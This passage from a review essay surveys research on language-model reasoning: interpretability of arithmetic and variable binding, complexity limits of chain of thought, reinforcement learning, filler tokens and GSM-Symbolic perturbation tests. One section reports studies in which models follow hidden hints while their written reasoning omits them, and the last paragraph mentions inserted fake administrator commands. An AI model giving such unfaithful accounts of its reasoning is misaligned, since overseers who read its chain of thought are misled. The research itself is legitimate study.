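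The copying experiment shows that these heads can change the answer, and the switching-off experiment shows that the model needs them. Together they are good evidence that Llama3-70B binds variables when it solves this puzzle. However, the puzzle is very simple, and the abstraction is imperfect because the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

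In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller transformers on similar puzzles to find out when such a mechanism develops. Their networks also formed symbol abstraction heads but completed the puzzle differently. They stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector and then, depending on the rule, rotated those parts so that the right word reached the output. We therefore can't assume that every model solves the task as Llama3-70B does.

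In an experiment by Li and Webb, the variety of the training data affected how symbolic a network became more than the network's design did. They measured this by swapping the network's internal codes for A and B and counting how often its answer changed to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never changed in networks trained on 200 different examples and always changed in those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it changed 5 percent of the time after training on two rules and 95 percent after training on ten. Removing parts of the transformer design that seemed useful for handling symbols made little difference, and even a much simpler type of network showed the same signs.

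In another version, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The networks still scored close to 100 percent on ordinary test puzzles, but their answers almost never flipped. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. These networks had learned which tokens go where, which ordinary test scores did not show.

### Tracing a single answer

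Yang and colleagues compared matched puzzles, whereas Lindsey and colleagues started from a single prompt and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered it. They built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million units called *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They mapped which features influence which others. Because the map describes the approximation, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activity in the real model.

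In one such test, the researchers replaced Texas with California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In others, they suppressed one part of the chain at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that prompt the model to name a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. So the model works out which state is meant and what kind of answer to give in partly separate processes, and then combines them.

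*How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) describes causal tests on a more formal task, reasoning with statements joined by words such as "and" and "if". The language models Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B used surprisingly similar strategies, which resembled human ones.

Such a trace can show how a model reached a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. Their method takes attention patterns as given, so it does not account for why each attention head attends where it does, which is part of what Yang and colleagues set out to explain.

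### Arithmetic by many small rules

Schools teach addition as a symbolic procedure. Pupils add the digits column by column, carry where necessary and can do this for numbers of any length. Language models don't seem to do this when they answer immediately. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One estimates the sum, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

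In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something even less like the school method in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all open models. They call it a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

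About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, were enough to get correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 percent of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because neurons for other patterns also supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, the neurons for the relevant patterns together gave the right answer slightly less support, though no fewer patterns applied.

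These results are evidence that the models have neither memorised whole sums nor learned a general method. But the models had little opportunity to use the school method, which works digit by digit. Llama3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so 226 is not split into three digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process digits separately might work differently. They also defined the categories of rules themselves, and neurons that seem to a person to follow separate rules could belong to one mechanism.

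There is some evidence that neural networks can reason with symbols. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each giving the remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5 or 10. To add 6 and 8, the module adds the remainders on each circle separately. The results on the circles for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4, which all fit 14. Larger circles, such as one for 100, distinguish 14 from numbers with the same remainders, such as 24.

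The model uses the same module for weekdays and months. To find the month that comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. When the researchers changed the module's output, the model's answer changed to a different month. But they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal, and they call their account compelling but incomplete.

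The two accounts of arithmetic may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like a narrow rule by itself, but it could be part of the circle for 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular representations and regard them as one part of a larger mechanism. The accounts differ in how much they suggest the model can generalise. A module that works for numbers, weekdays and months is closer to a rule with variables than a collection of rules for particular ranges is. But Goodfire thinks the larger circles are somewhat imprecise, so the module, unlike the school method, isn't guaranteed to give a correct result for numbers of any size.

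In all of these arithmetic experiments, the model answered without first writing out its working. A model that does write it out can handle one column at a time, so its arithmetic may not have the same limits.

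## Do written intermediate steps carry the reasoning?

Language models usually answer reasoning questions much better when they write a chain of thought first, but the reasoning may not happen in the text. A model could reach an answer internally and then write a plausible justification, or it could benefit from the extra tokens regardless of their content. Complexity theory explains why written steps should matter for some problems, and researchers have tested whether they matter in practice by removing, replacing or tampering with the steps.

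### Why one pass is not enough

To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A longer problem adds more positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no more layers. So the number of operations it can perform in sequence for each token doesn't grow with the length of the problem.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a ball is under the cup in place 2. Someone swaps the cups in places 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. A person can follow the ball with a finger from 2 to 5, then to 4, then to 1. A model that answers without writing intermediate steps has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, merge the results in pairs, and continue until one rearrangement is left. That takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and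 twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

A chain of thought avoids this limit. If the model writes down the ball's place after every swap, each new place depends only on the previous one and the next swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how the model turns a result from its upper layers into a token, which is then available at its input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains in terms of circuits that writing down an intermediate result resets its depth to zero.

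Unlike merging in pairs, another method might need the same few rounds for any number of swaps. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such methods TC⁰. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) defines TC⁰ as the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using simple gates such as "and", "or", "not" and "majority". The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In the larger class NC¹, depth may grow with the logarithm of the length, as it does when we merge in pairs.

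Tracking a ball among five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so it has a fixed-depth method only if every problem in NC¹ does. Most theorists believe that some do not, but nobody has proved it. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that fixed-depth shortcuts exist whenever the possible rearrangements have an algebraic property called solvability, which holds for three or four cups but not for five.

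### How much written steps add in theory

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write. Earlier work, including Merrill and Sabharwal's own, had shown that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute | Example |
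|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot track the ball among five cups |
| About log n | At most slightly more | Cannot tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more | Can track the ball |
| About n² | Every procedure that takes about n² steps, and possibly more | Can tell whether a route exists |
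| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Can solve linear equalities |

A finite-state machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and each new input moves it to a state that depends on the input and the current state. In the cup game, the states are the five places. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It includes most problems people consider practical to solve.

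The positive results rest on a proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Its earlier tokens record what the machine wrote and where, so it can use them to work out what any part of the tape now holds. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in a survey of such results that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps.

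The "cannot" entries in the table apply to inputs of unlimited length. They assume that certain complexity classes differ and that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The "can" entries assume an idealised form of attention, in which each head averages equally over the positions it selects and ignores all others. They also assume a slight change to the usual way of rescaling vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

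### What training finds

These theorems show what a transformer could do with ideal weights, but training may never produce them. Models that answer immediately make mistakes long before they run out of layers. In an experiment in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), three to five named objects changed places and a model had to say immediately where one of them was. Accuracy was 100 percent after one swap, 88 to 94 percent after two, and 40 to 75 percent after three or four. Four swaps can be merged in pairs in two rounds, so a shortage of layers can hardly explain the errors.

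A likelier explanation is that the models never learned to merge. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, tracks the contents of a set of boxes. The model processed all the changes in parallel at the last token instead of building up the state from one layer to the next, and this led to various failures.

Written steps help, but not as reliably as the theory allows. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* gave ten models five documents that describe 1,000 room swaps. Reasoning in writing, three models solved all five documents, and five models solved at most one. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), frontier models did well on simpler kinds of tracking but fell to chance on harder kinds once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000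 tokens. Some of these harder problems have solvable rearrangements, for which fixed-depth shortcuts exist, so the theoretical limit can't explain the models' failures on them.

Other network designs can avoid the limit. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) presented the task of tracking rearrangements as computer code that occasionally prints the current state. Certain recurrent networks, which carry a state from token to token, learned the task very well, while transformers still failed. But recurrent networks can't look up arbitrary details in a long text, because their state has a fixed size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a design that combines recurrent networks with transformers and can represent both tracking and look-up.

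### What a written chain adds in practice

Researchers discovered the benefit of written steps by experiment, before most of this theory existed. In 2022, a team led by Jason Wei showed a language model a few worked solutions and asked it to answer in the same style. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this increased accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16 to 47 percent. Other researchers soon found that the examples were often unnecessary, because adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also improved performance on many problems.

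To measure such gains, researchers compare a model's accuracy with written steps to its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only 4 of 20 published comparisons had prevented the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. This is hard to prevent because many models reason in writing unprompted. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time.

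The team therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. They either asked the model for the final answer only (a requested answer) or wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens (a forced answer). The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. With its reasoning mode off, a chain of thought improved its accuracy on competition mathematics by only 2.7 percentage points over requested answers, but by 16.0 points over forced answers. When asked for the final answer alone, the model had still written long answers to 79 percent of the questions.

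This unrequested working appears to have helped. On the competition mathematics test, the open-weight models' long answers were correct 38.0 percent of the time. On the same questions, their forced answers were correct 17.7 percent of the time and their full chains of thought 46.9 percent. When the team used forced answers to measure accuracy without written steps, the more accurate of the 29 models gained more from writing steps. This pattern almost disappeared when the team used requested answers instead.

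Chains of thought help more with some tasks than others. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points. The models could find the facts in the text they were given and had few steps to perform, so a chain of thought added little.

### Rewarding correct answers

Prompting draws on what a model has already learned about working through problems. Reasoning models are also trained to do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 partly because a program can check the results of many reasoning tasks. The program might compare a number with the known answer, run tests on code or verify a proof.

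In a common version of this training, the model writes several solutions to each problem. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) specifies. Training then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or mark individual steps, so the model can develop any method that leads to correct answers.

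Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new. A popular test gives the original, or base, model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts. In 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. If training raises the success rate to 50 percent per attempt, the trained model does far better on a single try but only slightly better with 256. Researchers call the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts *pass@k*.

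*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an influential study that ran this test. Training on checkable answers often improved accuracy on a single attempt but did not expand the set of problems that models could solve given many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. One possible reason is that when every solution in a group is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. It therefore learns least from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The 2026 paper argues that arranging the training problems into a suitable curriculum can overcome this.

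In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what the training changes in a single solution. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a version they had trained on checkable answers. Training increased accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice of next token wherever the two models preferred different tokens. Replacing about 4 percent of the tokens this way increased the base model's accuracy to 18.4 percent, an improvement about 90 percent as large as the gain from training.

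Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent. Later choices contributed more, and they involved more than a habit of pausing to check. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. The mixture also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts, 67.5 percent against 61.4 percent, because it kept more of the base model's variety.

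This supports the view that the base model already has most of the necessary skills, since it wrote 96 percent of the tokens. But the few tokens from the trained model changed what the base model wrote next. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's and contained about 250 tokens each from the trained model. The base model could not have supplied those tokens itself. When the team used the base model's most likely token at the same points, accuracy was only 14.7 percent. These results come from a four-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens per solution. The leading models receive far more training of this kind, which could change them more.

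The distinction between adding ability and drawing out existing ability is also less clear for long solutions. Suppose a proof requires ten good choices and the base model makes each one time in ten. It would finish the proof once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each chance to nine in ten, the model will succeed about a third of the time. Training would then have made a practically unreachable proof feasible just by raising the odds of choices the base model could already make.

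### What models solve without writing

If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, those steps are not essential to the solution. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured how well models can do this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). One of the simpler questions is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. To answer "radon", a model has to retrieve Tesla's age at death, 86, and then use it to find the element, without writing "86".

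Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of such two-step questions correctly and 34 percent of those with three steps. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7 and 3.9 percent. No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini's results are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning mode can't be turned off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but he may have missed a few hidden chains of thought. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better.

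The effect of writing is easier to see in mathematics. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6 percent when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The immediate score is impressive, since some of these problems would take a good student several minutes, but the model needed writing for about half of the problems it could solve.

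Greenblatt built this set because models seemed to have memorised the answers to better-known ones. On MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 80 and 90 percent without written steps and was no more likely to fail hard problems than easy ones, as one would expect if it was recalling the answers. Ariel and colleagues also took their competition problems from MATH, so the 16-point gain they measured for Qwen4-Max may understate how much written steps help with unfamiliar mathematics.

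Memory can also distort the results for questions about facts. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Even the more recent models Greenblatt tested may owe some of their success to having learned real facts thoroughly. When he put tables with all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75 percent of those with four steps. Recalling facts seems to limit these models at least as much as linking them does.

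### Is the answer ready before the chain begins?

If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, any steps it does write may not contribute to its answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this with problems such as "b = 3 + 2, a = 1 + b, what is a?" Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 69 percent of them directly. When asked to show its working, it wrote the expected steps almost every time.

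An earlier study trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read intermediate results from a model's internal vectors. Before the model had written anything, the probe could identify b in about half of the problems and a in fewer than a fifth. The 2026 researchers got 64 percent for b and 32 percent for a. But a probe can succeed because the vectors contain the numbers 3 and 2, even if the model has not yet added them, so the researchers also changed the vectors. When they altered the part that seemed to hold b, while controlling for the copied digits, the value that the model later wrote for b hardly changed. The model apparently worked out b when it came to write it, rather than using a value prepared in advance.

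Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, probed models' internal states for signs of later steps in many kinds of task and found no plan for the whole chain. Neither study shows that this is always true. A model may have the answer before it starts writing if the problem is easier or more closely resembles the training data.

Researchers can also test whether a model depends on its written steps by interfering with them. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted a mistake, then asked the model for its final answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the text. On some tasks the model usually gave the same answer with or without the full chain, while on others the answer often changed. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) mentions a later study in which a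 small model, trained on artificial tasks, did use the intermediate results it wrote.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

Even when the written steps affect the answer, they may omit something else that affects it. To test this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark favoring one option. If the model chooses that option only when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

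Written intermediate steps often don't carry the reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions with a misleading pattern, such as the first option always being correct. The models followed the pattern and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned it. Brauer and colleagues summarise a later study in which reasoning models, in many settings, mentioned the hints they had used less than 20 percent of the time, although in some settings the rate was much higher.

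These experiments show that a chain of thought is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, but not that the model makes no use of it. A hint lets the model skip the problem, so there may be little reasoning left for the text to carry. In the cup game with a thousand swaps and no hint, the model has no such shortcut, and it can hardly leave out the ball's positions if it needs them to continue. Scott Emmons and colleagues similarly argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads it.

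### Dots in place of steps

Perhaps the most direct test is to keep the extra tokens but remove their meaning. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of full stops and found no benefit over answering immediately. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use such *filler tokens*, but only with special training.

More recent large models benefit from filler without any such training. In Greenblatt's mathematics test, counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, and so did repeating the problem. Numbers, dots and meaningless Latin worked about equally well as filler. Filler also accounts for some of the results on recalled facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions correctly with filler and 46 percent without it.

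Brauer and colleagues examined the internal vectors of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they processed filler. On short systems of equations, such as "x = 51, y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?", filler increased DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. When the team translated the vectors at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled, they found intermediate results such as the value of y. In a task that required adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3's vectors contained both facts even when the answer was wrong, but they did not contain the sum.

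To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers copied the internal state at the filler dots from one problem to another. The problems had the form "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", and each pair differed only in the fact to recall. Copying raised the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of likely tokens, and in 13 percent of cases the model gave that answer. So the model does some of its calculation at the dots, though not all of it.

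Filler helps a model in a different way from written steps, so its benefit doesn't show that the words in a chain of thought are irrelevant. A row of dots gives the model more positions to work with in parallel, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. Written steps can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, which dots can't do because they are the same for every problem. The internal measurements fit this account. With filler, DeepSeek V3's intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

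Filler also helped much less than real reasoning. In Greenblatt's test, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while real reasoning raised it by roughly 46. The comparison isn't perfect, since the chain of thought could be much longer than the filler. But the extra length is unlikely to explain the difference, because accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell when Greenblatt added much more filler.

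A model can also reuse its intermediate results without putting them into words. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes Coconut, a method that feeds the model's internal vectors back into its input instead of turning them into tokens. The essential feature of a chain of thought may therefore be that later computations can build on earlier results, with ordinary language as one convenient way to store them.

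### Useful text or reasoning?

On one reading of this evidence, a chain of thought only imitates the worked solutions a language model has learned from, and the imitation happens to make the right answer more probable. This reading extends the view of Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine likely words without understanding them.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept much of this description but reject the conclusion. They define reasoning by what it achieves, namely solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A model can do this by imitating thinking aloud, testing different approaches and correcting itself, so they count the imitation as a form of reasoning. They add that people also learn to reason by copying others and often apply methods they don't fully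 understand. But they expect the models' reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish reasoning from computation. People have causal theories about the world, which allow them to reject a claim as impossible even if it resembles many true ones. On this view, a language model only relates inputs to outputs and therefore can't make strict deductions. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people usually aren't expert causal reasoners either, and that the models' ability to correct themselves suggests more capacity than the objection allows. The objection has some force for practical questions about the physical world, but it seems much weaker for the cup game or the grandparent rule, where the problem includes every fact and rule needed to solve it.

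Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that recreating human-level cognition with current AI methods would require impossible amounts of computation, even under idealised conditions. Their claim is about cognition as a whole and could be true even if models reason well in mathematics or logic, so it does not establish whether a particular chain of thought carries the reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie also consider whether the text might describe a symbolic process that has already taken place inside the network. They see little evidence that models can describe their own computations so precisely, and the hint experiments give further reason to doubt it. The results on small arithmetic problems suggest that the model computes a value as it writes it and that later steps can then read that value from the text, which would make the text more than decoration but less than a report of completed reasoning.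 If someone changed the ball's written position halfway through the cup game and every later position changed to match, the text would be serving as memory, as in a symbolic program.

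## Do models still succeed when familiar problems are altered?

Researchers take a problem that was probably in a language model's training data, change details that do not affect how it is solved, and see whether accuracy falls. A teacher might likewise change the names and numbers in a word problem to find out whether a pupil understands how to solve it or has memorised the worked answer.

A drop in accuracy on altered problems suggests pattern matching only if they are as hard and as clear as the originals, which is difficult to arrange. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence can change the question's apparent meaning. Much of the disagreement about these tests is about such side effects.

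### One school problem in four versions

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which chains of thought were first shown to help. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 of these problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple. One of the problems is about a collection of toys. The last two rows below follow the team's scheme but use invented details.

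| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie gives her nephew 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings to play with. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| Template | [Name] gives her [relative] x blocks, y stuffed animals and z rings. A new tube of balls brings the total to t. | t − (x + y + z) |
| Variant | Maria gives her cousin 47 blocks, 23 stuffed animals and 36 rings. A new tube of balls brings the total to 226. | 226 − 106 = 120 |
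| Variant with an irrelevant clause | The same, but five of the blocks are slightly smaller than the others. | Still 120 |

The template works like the grandparent rule, because the same steps give the right answer whatever values the placeholders take. A program fills in the values at random and checks that they are consistent with each other.

### What the Apple study found

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 language models on them. Each model received eight worked examples and then reasoned step by step. The team also wrote harder versions with extra conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes a quarter off any bill above $10, so the same call costs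 $18.

These are the accuracies of five of the models, in percent:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

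Changing numbers usually lowered scores more than changing names did. Gemma 2 9B scored 88.6 percent with new names only, 83.1 percent with new numbers only and 79.1 percent with both. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and concluded that the models' performance looked more like sophisticated pattern matching. They suggested that the models imitated solution steps from their training data.

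The table only partly supports such a general conclusion. Changing the names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's performance, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with two extra conditions as with none. Most of the models were small. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, pointed out that only one of the open models, Gemma 2 27B, was even medium-sized.

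Mirzadeh and colleagues also mention that some of the original problems may have been in the training data. If so, the models' scores on the originals were too high, and their scores on the variants are more accurate. A model that solves 79 percent of problems with numbers it has never seen together is doing more than repeating memorized answers.

The most striking evidence came from adding irrelevant clauses to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems with such clauses was lower than on the full GSM8K test, by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini.

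The team then replaced the eight worked examples with solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Phi-3-medium hardly improved, from 29.4 to 30.2 percent, but the much weaker Gemma 2B rose from 4.7 to 48.3 percent. This is odd if the mistakes come from copying familiar steps, because a model that copied the steps in front of it would have ignored the extra clause and done well, as Gemma 2B may have done. The stronger models seem to have mistakenly used the clause in their solutions.

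### The statistics behind the smaller drops

Scores on 100 questions depend partly on luck. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across the 50 sets of variants were more than 12 points apart, although every set required the same reasoning. The original problems are one more set, so a model could do a few points better on them by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test, so the test did not account for this possibility.

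Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models and took this uncertainty into account. For each model they fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and u accounts for some templates being easier than others. A negative b means the model does worse on variants. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times and refitted the equation each time. The difference between originals and variants was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

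They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had reported no significant increase in range. In the toy problem, for example, the original total was 62, but the template only allows totals of 100 or more. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which grow by one with each extra digit. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the variant in the table above scores 6.9. When they added this measure to the equation, four of the eight differences were no longer significant. Arithmetic errors may therefore explain at least part of those four models' apparent failure to reason.

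Finally, they rewrote the worked examples in four other styles, two in ordinary language and two in computer code. For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant in any of the new styles. The other three seemed to have different weaknesses. Phi-2 did worse on variants in both ordinary-language styles but not when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that its arithmetic is weak. Gemma 2B stopped doing worse when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, perhaps because the list helped it bind variables.

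Even after the re-evaluation, some models may rely on patterns learned in training. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse on variants only when given the original examples, and larger numbers reduced their accuracy little or not at all, so Długosz and colleagues had no other explanation for the difference. Llama 3 8B no longer showed a significant difference in the new ordinary-language styles, partly because it often gave no answer. With only 100 templates, the analysis could also miss small differences. But a drop that is hard to detect in 12 of 20 mostly small models is weak evidence that language models can't reason.

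Długosz and colleagues did not test the versions with extra conditions or irrelevant clauses. They also left out OpenAI's models and all models released since the Apple study.

### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

Apple did not release the math problems to which it had added irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 usable new problems in the same style, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

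But many of the new clauses were ambiguous. One said that officials had later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. GPT-5.5 checked every clause and accepted only 117 as irrelevant, such as one saying that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On these problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. According to the post, the models had reasonably assumed that the added facts mattered, since people seldom mention a fact in a question for no reason.

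This explanation suits the baskets better than the kiwis, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. The check may also have removed clauses that were irrelevant but tempting, which a good test needs. When a second, more lenient model did the checking, it accepted 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12 percent, and there was still no clear drop. The result is therefore less likely to depend on an overly strict filter, though neither set is the one Apple used.

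Golsefid (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Golsefid used a language model to produce 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 original problems, and automatic checks to reject faulty ones. The alterations included new wording, spelling mistakes, unusual layouts and irrelevant sentences, each at several strengths. The scores give more weight to heavily altered problems. Irrelevant sentences reduced GPT-4o mini's score from 89 to 68 percent but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash or the reasoning model o4-mini. These two models also coped well with the other alterations. Both are now old, so newer models probably do at least as well.

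Two kinds of change caused trouble for all four models in the study. One was an added instruction that conflicted with the task, ranging from a gentle hint at the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. A model that obeys such a command gets the answer wrong because it followed the wrong instruction, so the error doesn't show that it can't do the sum.

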